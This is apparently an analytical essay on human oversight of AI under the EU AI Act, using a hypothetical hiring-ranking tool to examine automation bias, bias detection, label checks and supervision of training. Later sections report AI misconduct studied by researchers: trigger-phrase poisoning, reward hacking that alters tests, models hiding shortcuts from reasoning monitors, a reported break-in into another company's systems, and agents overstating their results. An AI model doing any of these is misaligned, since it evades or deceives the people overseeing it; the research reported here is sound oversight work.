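Participants often disregarded the model's advice. They picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two steps apart, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But participants didn't disregard the model more when it was discriminatory, so its preference still skewed their choices overall.

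The warning may have failed because it described the model as a whole. Knowing that a tool favours men doesn't tell a recruiter which man it has ranked too high. Reviewers' loyalties also matter. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The task, adding up numbers, was artificial, but it is hard to see why real work would make the pattern easier to spot. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

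### A case where review helped

Real recruiting data give a more favourable picture. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for candidates. Since 2023, a model has suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters can view or skip the suggestions. The data cover 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

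The study divided the share of available women whom the model or the recruiters selected by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means equal selection rates for women and men.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The model's top suggestions, with no human review | 0.70 |
| Those whom recruiters contacted from the model's list | 0.79 |
| Those whom recruiters found themselves after skipping the list | 0.81 |
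| Those whom recruiters found themselves after looking at the list | 0.88 |

The model's bias plausibly entered during development. Until 2021, recruiters could see candidates' names and photos, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned from the choices they made then. This is much like the software firm's problem with its old labels, and here human review corrected nearly a third of the gap. (The ratio rose by 0.09, out of the 0.30 needed for parity.)

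Results were fairer among candidates who received more attention from recruiters. Among the suggested candidates, the ratio was 0.65 for those whose summary a recruiter had only seen, 0.74 for those whose CV the recruiter had opened and 0.79 for those the recruiter contacted. The recruiters also had advantages over the participants in the experiments, because they recruited for a living, could search beyond the list and didn't see names or photos in the search results.

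Recruiters decided when to use the list, partly according to how difficult a vacancy looked, so the vacancies in the last two rows may differ in other ways. The ratio compares all available men and women, who may not be equally qualified for a given job. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired.

It isn't clear how recruiters improved the ratio. Kaya and Bogers think recruiters may have aimed for variety, consciously or not. Or they may have corrected individual misjudgments that happened to affect women more often. If so, reviewing cases one at a time can reduce a fault that spans many cases without anybody noticing it. But the recruiters' corrections didn't repair the model, which Jobindex never retrained during the study, so every new list started with the same skew and recruiters had to make the same corrections again.

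### What a recruiter can infer from 200 applicants

Suppose a recruiter watches for unequal treatment by a ranking tool that advances 30% of one group and 24% of another. After 100 applicants from each group, if the sample matches those rates exactly, the recruiter has seen 30 people advance from the first group and 24 from the second.

The standard error measures how much such a difference would vary by chance from one sample to the next. For two groups of 100, it is

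√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 100) ≈ 0.063,

or 6.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 6 points, which is less than one standard error. The data fit anything from an 18-point advantage for the first group to a 6-point advantage for the second, so the recruiter can't tell the difference from chance. In roughly one sample in six, the group that the tool treats worse would come out level or ahead.

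A larger sample solves the problem. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of people needed in each group is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.06² ≈ 855.

With only 100 in each group, the chance of detecting the difference is about 16%.

Rules of thumb don't avoid this difficulty. US guidelines treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign, and 24% is exactly 80% of 30%, so that gap would not trigger the warning. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a tool that selects three of ten women and four of ten men, which fails the test with a ratio of 75%. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the standard error of the difference is about 21 points. An overseer who flagged every such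 list would mostly be reacting to random variation.

Researchers can make the same mistake. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to decide on parole for invented profiles based on real cases. Participants decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with both the recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias, in varying order. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates was 27 points alone, 17 with the recommendations and 11 with the chart added, which looks like a large improvement.

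However, participants judged 8 cases alone, 16 with AI and 32 with the chart. Someone with the participants' 60% accuracy who treated both groups identically would still show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32, by chance. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of cases made no significant difference, but on this measure chance accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The charts also didn't significantly reduce how often participants agreed with the AI, which went from 59% to 57%.

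### What monitoring across cases adds

The supermarket chain has far more data than any one recruiter looks at. If half the applicants are women, six lists of 300 contain about 900 women and 900 men, which is enough to detect the 6-point difference. A single recruiter might handle that many lists in two or three weeks. But recruiters are looking for the best candidates, don't keep a tally by sex, and don't read most of the applications.

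Differences that affect small groups take longer to detect. Suppose the tool advances 30% of younger applicants and 24% of those over 55, who make up 2% of the total. Detecting that difference requires about 407 older applicants, which means checking about 20,000 applications, or 68 lists. One recruiter would need about six months to do this, while five recruiters who pooled their results would need less than six weeks. The software firm could do it even faster by combining results from several clients.

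An analyst can also find out where a difference arises. The Jobindex study compared the model's suggestions with the people recruiters contacted and found that the suggestions were more skewed. Without that comparison, the company might have trained its recruiters when the larger problem was in the model. The study also broke the figures down by occupation. Women's rate was 0.37 times men's in telecommunications jobs and 1.39 times men's in executive management, a difference that a single overall ratio would have hidden.

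To do this, the analyst needs to know who belongs to which group. Jobindex stopped asking candidates about gender in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names for many CVs. This worked well for gender, but first names are a poor indicator of age and don't reveal disability.

A dashboard that tracks sex and age won't show a penalty for employment gaps unless an analyst also records those gaps, although it might show a lower rate for women as a result. Frequent testing also causes false alarms. If the chain tests a fair tool every month at the 5% significance level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Even a real difference between groups doesn't prove unfair treatment, because the groups may have applied for different jobs or have different qualifications.

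The most serious limit is timing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that reviewing aggregate performance scales well but "sees individual harm late". In the example of older applicants, the tool would have held back about 24 people before the chain had enough data to notice. Monitoring can protect later applicants, but the jobs those 24 people applied for have probably gone to others. Monitoring also gives the chain only a difference between two numbers, which somebody at the firm must still trace to a cause in the labels, the target or the model.

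### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Article 14 directly addresses these weaknesses only by requiring providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act names, although overseers are also prone to others, such as confirmation bias. The drafting history doesn't explain the choice.

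Laux and Ruschemeier expect many providers to treat a warning notice as enough, but think that would be a mistake. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that has no effect doesn't meet that requirement. They argue that providers should have to take measures to make automation bias less likely, such as designing an interface that slows decisions down.

The experiments support their reading. The Joint Research Centre's participants received a clear warning about the discriminatory model but followed that model as often as the fair one. The warning concerned discrimination rather than overreliance, so the experiment isn't a direct test of Article 14, but it gives little reason to expect warnings to help much. In-Mind calls the Act's approach to oversight "empirically naïve" at best. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, written by the researchers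 who ran the CV-screening experiment, similarly argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short.

There is a reasonable case for the softer wording, because measures against overreliance can make people distrust good advice, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study already ignored much of the advice they received. Laux and Ruschemeier accept this risk and don't want the law to prescribe particular measures for every system. They would rather the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that what counts as adequate can change with the evidence.

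A second dispute is about who is responsible. The awareness duty names only the provider, but many causes of automation bias, such as workload, tiredness and lack of accountability, are under the deployer's control. Even if the firm designs a careful interface, the chain can still give each recruiter only two hours for 300 applications. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26, which requires deployers to give overseers the necessary training and support, as extending the duty to deployers such as the chain. This reading is plausible, but a deployer could contest it because Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

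Enforcement would be difficult under any interpretation. A single decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and the time stamps in the logs. If a recruiter confirmed 30 rankings in two minutes, for example, an expert could say with some confidence that no real review took place. If the recruiter took longer and there was no agreed correct ranking, it would be harder to show that they deferred too much to the system.

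Even the stricter reading would mainly help people catch faults that are visible in a single case. A recruiter with no automation bias who read every application carefully and formed an independent view would still have seen only 100 people from each group.

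## Can people effectively supervise data curation and training?

A recruiter who has seen 100 applicants from each group usually can't tell a biased ranking tool from chance. The software firm's data staff are better placed, because they have all 50,000 old applications before the model has ranked anyone. Suppose one client supplied 6,000 of them, and its recruiters had invited 18 of the 900 applicants with an employment gap (2%) and 765 of the other 5,100 (15%). The standard error of that 13-point difference is about 0.7 points, so chance can't explain it. An engineer could count these invitations in a few minutes without reading the applications.

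Someone has to think of the comparison and interpret the difference, as when monitoring a tool in use. If the records have no field for employment gaps, an engineer must work them out from the dates on each CV. The counts are accurate only if the labels are, and someone has to check the labels by reading.

### Wrong labels and disputed labels

Errors are common even in widely used test sets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten of them, covering images, text and audio, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Software picked out suspicious labels for people to judge, and they confirmed an error in 51% of cases. Checking labels at random would have found an error in only about one in 30, so the software made human checking roughly 15 times as productive, although people never saw the errors it missed.

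Errors also cluster in particular parts of a dataset. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck a widely used exam-style test for comparing language models. They estimated that 6.5% of all questions contained an error, but found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. The average error rate can therefore look tolerable even when one part of the data is close to useless.

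Some labels have no agreed correct value. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI paid contractors to rank a model's answers. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They had passed a screening test and worked from written instructions, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all the disagreement.

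Hiring labels are mostly of this kind. If two recruiters read the same application and only one would offer an interview, a supervisor can't say which label is wrong. China's rule that annotators and reviewers must be different people would catch careless work but wouldn't settle the disagreement. The supervisor can still learn from disagreements like this. If two recruiters label the same 200 applications separately and most of their disagreements involve career changers, the firm's instructions are probably unclear about how to label those applicants.

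### What a check costs

Suppose a larger company has one million labelled applications and a checker needs 30 seconds for each. Reading them all would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work, and would cost €250,000 at €30 an hour.

A random sample is far cheaper. If about 3% of the labels are wrong, the number of records needed to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, is

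1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 1,120.

Reading them takes a little over nine hours and costs about €280. The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the whole data set, so the firm would need nearly as large a sample for its 50,000 applications.

However, checking a sample measures the error rate but leaves most of the errors in the data. At a 3% error rate, the million records contain 30,000 wrong labels, of which the checker would find about 34. That is enough to decide whether the data are fit for training. To correct the remaining errors, the company would need to trace them to a cause or use software to find likely ones.

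A random sample is also nearly useless for checking small groups. If a group makes up 1,000 of a million records (0.1%), a sample of 1,120 contains about one of them on average, and about a third of such samples contain none. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the records into groups and sampling each separately. In this example, a checker could read all 1,000 of the group's records.

| What the checker reads | Records | Hours at 30 seconds each |
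|---|---|---|
| All one million applications | 1,000,000 | 8,333 |
| Random sample | 1,120 | 9.3 |
| Everyone in the 0.1% group | 1,000 | 8.3 |
| Random sample and everyone in the group | about 2,120 | 17.7 |
| All of the firm's 50,000 applications | 50,000 | 417 |

Suppose 20% of the small group's labels are wrong, compared with 3% of everyone else's. The overall error rate would be 3.02%, so no estimate for the whole data set would reveal the problem, but the checker would find about 200 errors by reading the group's records. When combining the results, the checker must give the small group its true weight of 0.1%. Pooling the 2,120 records without weighting would give an error rate of 11%.

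The checker has to know who belongs to the group, which is difficult for characteristics such as disability because EU law lets companies process that data only under strict conditions. Checking also can't supply missing data. Reading the firm's 1,000 applications from people over 55 would take the same 8.3 hours, but the data would still include only 40 invited applicants from that group.

In thirty seconds, a reviewer can see whether a label matches the recorded outcome or a record belongs to the wrong person, but can't judge whether the applicant deserved an interview. At four minutes per record, reviewing the random sample would take 75 hours, which most companies could still manage. Reviewing all 50,000 of the firm's applications would take about 3,300 hours.

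### More text than anyone can read

These methods are limited for a large language model because it has too much training data for people to read in full. At 250 words a minute, a person reads roughly 20,000 tokens an hour. Ten trillion tokens would take one person 500 million hours, or about 57,000 years of nonstop reading.

Sampling still works for common problems. A supervisor could check a random sample of about a thousand documents to estimate what share of the whole set is spam or in the wrong language. Rare problems are much harder to find this way. If a problem occurs in a fraction *p* of documents, a reader needs a random sample of about 3/*p* documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. For a problem in one document per million, that means about three million documents.

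Even very rare documents in the training data can change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. If the same number sufficed for a model trained on ten trillion tokens, in documents of 1,000 tokens each, one document in 40 million would be malicious. A reviewer would have to read about 120 million documents for a good chance of finding one, which would take a million hours at 30 seconds each.

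When a training dataset is too large for people to read, they have to supervise the filtering software instead. They decide what the filters should remove, then read samples of what the software kept and what it discarded. Reading the discarded text matters because a filter for offensive language, for example, might also remove accounts of discrimination.

Even an accurate filter may not remove the behaviour that worries the company. Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated supervised fine-tuning in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* In this method, a model learns to imitate example answers, which are often written by another model called the teacher. Researchers at Google DeepMind had found that removing answers with an unwanted trait often did surprisingly little to remove the trait from the new model.

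Two of the traits Engels and Nanda studied, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test, came largely from the teacher model. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the traits, but deleting those prompts and answers didn't. They still don't know which examples carry the traits past the filter. The examples may contain very mild versions of the traits that are hard to detect. Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from a closely related teacher through data unrelated to that trait.

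This is informal research on one family of models, and the third trait, negative emotion, depended less on the teacher. Even so, a supervisor might read every example, approve each one on good grounds, and still pass a fault on to the trained model, so the choice of teacher needs as much attention as the teacher's answers.

### Labels written by AI

Companies increasingly use AI to write labels too, because it is cheap and often does the job well. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on several thousand tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than $0.003 per label. At that price, the firm could relabel the suspect client's 6,000 applications for less than $18, and models have improved greatly since.

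By using a model's labels instead of recruiters' labels, the firm would replace one source of bias with another that it understands less well. The CV-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues based its moderate level of bias on tests of real language models, so a model's labels may not be neutral. Twenty tired recruiters make scattered mistakes that partly cancel out, but a single model tends to repeat the same mistake wherever the same situation occurs, so its labels can look consistent even when they are wrong.

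A stratified sample would suit this problem. The firm could take 150 applications with employment gaps and 150 without, have experienced recruiters label them without seeing the model's labels, and compare the two sets of labels. At four minutes per application, the labelling would take about 20 hours. If the recruiters and the model disagree mainly about people with gaps, someone needs to find out why before training starts.

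### What a supervisor can inspect during training

Once training starts, the supervisor can inspect what it rewards and what kind of model it produces, but has no list of decisions to read.

The objective is the easiest part to understand. For the ranking tool, it is a short piece of code that measures how well the model predicts interview invitations. A manager who can't program could still ask whether that is the right thing to predict.

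In reinforcement learning, a later training stage for most language models, the model attempts tasks and a reward signal makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The scores may come from a program, a person or another model. A supervisor can read the scoring rules, but reading the attempts that scored best is more useful. For example, if a model is learning to justify its rankings and the longest justifications score highest, the reward signal is faulty even if the rules look sensible.

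Test results reveal behaviour that nobody could predict from the rules. They need to be broken down by group, for the same reason that data samples do. They also cover only what someone thought to test. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

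A supervisor can find out roughly when the model started to mark down applicants for employment gaps by giving several saved versions of it the same 1,000 applications, and engineers can return to an earlier version. Establishing why a behaviour appeared is harder. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published it in December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Discussion of these pressures has so far been mostly qualitative, so a supervisor who asks engineers why a trait is spreading may still get an educated guess.

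### Where a halt is practical

Halting development costs least just before training begins, when the company has paid for the data but not the training run. At that point the supervisor can still change the target, exclude a client's records or ask for more applications from older people, but nobody has yet seen how the model behaves.

The firm has little reason to stop training the ranking tool partway through. A model of this size might finish training within an hour, so the firm can test the finished model and start again if the results are bad. Training a large language model can take months, so the supervisor needs scheduled checkpoints at which engineers test a saved version and somebody decides whether to continue.

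The spacing of these checkpoints affects how long a fault can go unexamined. Suppose a run takes 96 days at a steady pace and the company tests the model each time the computing power used so far doubles, on days 12, 24, 48 and 96. A fault that appears on day 49 would go unexamined for 47 days. Testing every 12 days would take eight evaluations instead of four, but the company would never lose much more than 12 days of work by going back to the last good version.

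The company also has to decide which result should stop the run. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so it falls as the model improves. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

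Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's loss figures, but pointed out that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which it doesn't cover. A halt rule based on one number is easy to apply, but engineers may find a way to improve the model without changing that number.

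Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People at OpenAI therefore had the authority to halt the work and used it, but they were responding to an incident that had already affected another company.

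Once a model is finished, the supervisor can test it before release and knows more about it than at any earlier stage. Such tests can measure large differences between models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested how often 20 models take a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company could run such a test before release and reject a model with a high rate. But by then it has paid for the whole training run, and the people deciding are under the most pressure to accept the result.

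### How a training error can weaken later monitoring

Researchers call this kind of shortcut "reward hacking". For example, a model might change the tests that a program has to pass instead of fixing the program. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a person or a monitoring program can often detect a shortcut by reading that reasoning.

Google gave an example in October 2026 of how training can damage this safeguard. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which engineers meant to penalise shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

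Someone relying on the written reasoning would have missed about 11 of every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run and 36 at the end. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking also became 26% more common, according to the passage of Google's safety report that Cheng quotes. A supervisor who tracked only the wording would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which makes it fairly clear that the penalty reaching the reasoning caused the drop in the other run. But Google analysed one small run that it didn't use for any released model, so the size of the effect may differ in other systems. The evidence supports the limited conclusion that a mistake in training can make a later check less reliable while the model appears to improve.

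Something similar could happen to the ranking tool if the firm built it on a language model that writes a justification for each score. Suppose testers noticed that some justifications mentioned employment gaps, and engineers trained the model not to write such justifications. The model might stop mentioning gaps but keep marking applicants down for them. The recruiter could then no longer spot the penalty by reading a single applicant's justification. To detect it, a supervisor would have to compare the scores of otherwise identical applications with and without a gap.

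### When AI does the development work

The discussion so far has assumed that people choose the data, write the scoring rules and decide what to test. That is less and less true at the leading AI companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its own model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

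IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records in July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most specific level. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude didn't work fully autonomously on any of the tasks, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

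The 26% therefore measures who does most of the work on a task, not how important the task is, how good the result was or how closely anyone supervised it. Claude also rated its own contribution. That rating could be biased in either direction, and few companies would accept an employee's self-rating without a check. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, says the concern behind the measure is that AI will make more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

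Decisions that look minor can also matter. Suppose the software firm asks an AI agent to clean its 50,000 applications. The agent finds 4,000 CVs whose employment dates aren't continuous, treats them as faulty and deletes them. Many belong to people with employment gaps. Under Article 10, the firm should be able to explain this data curation decision, but its staff may learn of it only if they read the log.

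Evidence suggests that people still make many of the important choices. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated "but humans remain involved", and that the process as a whole had not sped up significantly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one in a research paper the models hadn't seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This was an early version of the test, based on a single technique, and it provides little evidence about the routine work of preparing data, which AI already does well.

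Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Such false claims make supervision harder in practice, because a busy manager is likely to read the agent's summary of an experiment instead of the experiment itself.

### Who checks the agents

People can't review all of this work either. According to Сизов, more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code.

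Most of the checking is therefore automated. One Anthropic monitoring system examines agents' actions before they happen. In August, IT之家 reports, it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 actions. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination. About 50 of these, the highest-priority ones, go to a person.

If each transcript took half an hour to read, 50 would take 25 hours a week. Reading all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours, full-time work for 1,250 people. Having people read the top 50 is sensible if the software ranks the transcripts well, but it raises the same problem as the recruiter's ranked list. People will probably never see a harmful action that the software ranks low. Reading random samples of the lower-ranked transcripts would help to estimate how much the ranking misses, though the samples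 would need to be large if serious cases are rare.

The time available for supervision may also be shrinking. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's progress between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. At twice the pace, a team that used to have six months to study a model before the next comparable improvement would have three.

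People outside the company have even less evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

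Better records would help people supervise this work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track several things, including how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators could then examine evidence that the company won't publish, but they would have the same 100,000 flagged transcripts to review every week.

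## Should the human oversight duty extend to development?

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the supermarket chain to assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support. An extended duty would require the software firm to do the same for data curation and model training. Someone at the firm would have to examine the old applications, and would have the power to refuse a client's records or halt a training run.

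Few writers have taken a position on whether the human oversight duty should extend to development, and Laux comes closest. Others have written about blame, government algorithms or the overall burden of the Act, and readers can only infer what their arguments imply for development.

### Faults that recruiters can't reach

A recruiter who has seen 200 applicants usually can't tell bias from chance. An engineer with all 50,000 old applications can find the gap penalty by counting, and has to fix it only once. If the firm licenses the tool to 20 companies with five recruiters each and leaves the penalty in, 100 recruiters have to notice and correct it on every list until the firm retrains the model.

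Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that policymakers who distrust an algorithm should improve it, or stop using it if they can't. Such policymakers often want staff to overrule the algorithm regularly instead, but according to Green, people tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse.

However, Article 10 already requires the firm to examine its data for bias. The label fault shows that somebody should count the rejected applicants before training, but not that this person must also be able to stop the training. Some faults also appear only once the tool is in use, for instance if the chain redesigns its application form and the tool starts misreading part-time jobs as gaps in employment.

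### Who takes the blame

Another argument for extension is that responsibility should fall on those with the power to prevent harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can instead take the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

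Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off backup pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. They had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filters, one of which clogged and set off the accident. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

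Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies that made the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who blamed a failed investigation rather than the technology, yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the companies chose to use the system, Green considers them more responsible than the officers.

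The chain's recruiter is in a similar position. If a rejected applicant complains, the chain can point out that a trained recruiter had an override button and didn't use it. The people who kept the biased client's records may never hear of the complaint. If the firm had to appoint an overseer for its data, somebody there would be accountable for those records.

This argument has limits. Elish studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The firm is legally responsible for its data, whoever the newspapers blame. Moral crumple zones also tend to form just after a dramatic accident. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software error gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators had spent months on the causes before the press reported the accidents, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Bias in a ranking tool would probably also emerge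 slowly, through statistics, which would give investigators time to examine the labels.

A bigger problem is that the overseer of training could become the next moral crumple zone. Suppose the chief executive has promised the chain a launch date, and the head of data reluctantly approves the old applications to meet it. If the tool discriminates, the company can blame the head of data, who signed the form. Green would avoid this scapegoating by making an institution's leaders justify the decision to use an algorithm. Inside the company, that would mean giving the overseer the power to delay the launch, or having the chief executive sign too.

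Trade unionists have made the most direct calls for upstream responsibility. Writing about AI in machinery, Ståhl and Romani want accountability for new risks to rest with those who "design, manufacture, and deploy" the technology, not with workers. They imagine a case in which a forklift truck's emergency brake fails to recognise a person, and nobody can establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault because there is no record. The demands of industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, include mandatory risk assessments before deployment and accountability for harm that AI systems cause.

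None of these unionists asks for overseers of training, and Ståhl and Romani hold the deployer responsible as well as the maker. But their forklift example supports a modest extension of the oversight duty to development. Without a record of who examined the training data and what they found, it is hard to hold anyone involved in building the system to account.

### A person who can say no

Article 17 requires the firm to make somebody accountable for labelling, but that person may have no authority to delay training. If the labels look suspicious the day before training starts, a written procedure helps only if it gives the decision about whether to wait to someone who can postpone training.

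The usual objection is that approval becomes a formality. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) raises this problem for Article 14. Outsiders can see that a company assigned and trained an overseer, but "procedure is a poor proxy" for whether that overseer would step in when it mattered. A signature on a data set has the same weakness. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the Act places only minimal obligations on deployers to carry out oversight measures, so a development duty modeled on Article 26 would share that defect.

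Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. These conditions help to separate a real approver from a nominal one. An approver who can postpone training has causal power. Epistemic access requires more work, because the approver has to see samples of the applications and counts by group. A summary slide and ten minutes to review it are not enough. Self-control and fitting intentions are at risk if the approver's bonus depends on the launch date.

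The number of approvals matters too. A firm that retrains its tool every quarter would need four a year. A large company might start 500 training runs a month, most of them small experiments. Approving them all at ten minutes each would take 83 hours a month, about half a full-time job, and nobody could learn much about a training run in ten minutes. A duty that covered only versions the company intends to release would avoid most of these approvals.

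A firm could also test its approver by planting faults, as AESIA suggests for people who oversee a system in use. Engineers could alter a copy of the data so that one client seems to have rejected nearly everyone over 50, then see whether the approver refuses to approve it. This would show whether the approver looks for patterns or only checks that the paperwork is complete.

*Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the proposed AI Act, recommends testing empirically whether human oversight prevents harm in every high-risk application. Green also wants evidence that oversight works before a government relies on it. Both discuss oversight in use, but it seems fair to hold oversight of development to the same standard. The evidence on development is thin. Researchers have measured how well people review outputs and correct labels, but there seems to be no good experiment on whether a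 person with formal power to stop training uses it well.

Those who argue for a named person are therefore right about what Article 17 leaves out, but they have much weaker grounds for predicting that filling the gap would catch more faults.

### Training choices that limit later oversight

Some choices during development determine how much anyone can do afterwards. In Laux's example of a fully automated system that rejects card payments, the developers decide how likely fraud must be before the system rejects a payment, and after that nobody judges any particular payment. Laux calls this counterfactual influence, meaning that what a person did could have changed the output. Similarly, if the firm sets the ranking tool to display only 30 of 300 applicants, it has decided that the recruiter won't oversee the other 270.

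Writing about the 2021 proposal, Laux therefore argued that Article 14 should in principle remain open to all major stages of a system's life, including design and development. In Laux's view, developers should take on oversight responsibilities case by case, where there would otherwise be a gap. Laux mainly had in mind systems that continue to learn, because retraining returns a system from use to development and blurs the line between its developer and its user.

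This is narrower than a general duty to supervise training. It would apply most clearly if the firm retrained the ranking tool every month on recruiters' overrides. A recruiter's knowledge of the tool's weaknesses could then be out of date by the next vacancy, so somebody at the firm would need to compare each version with the previous one before recruiters received it. Laux's argument gives much less support for such a duty if the firm trained the tool only once.

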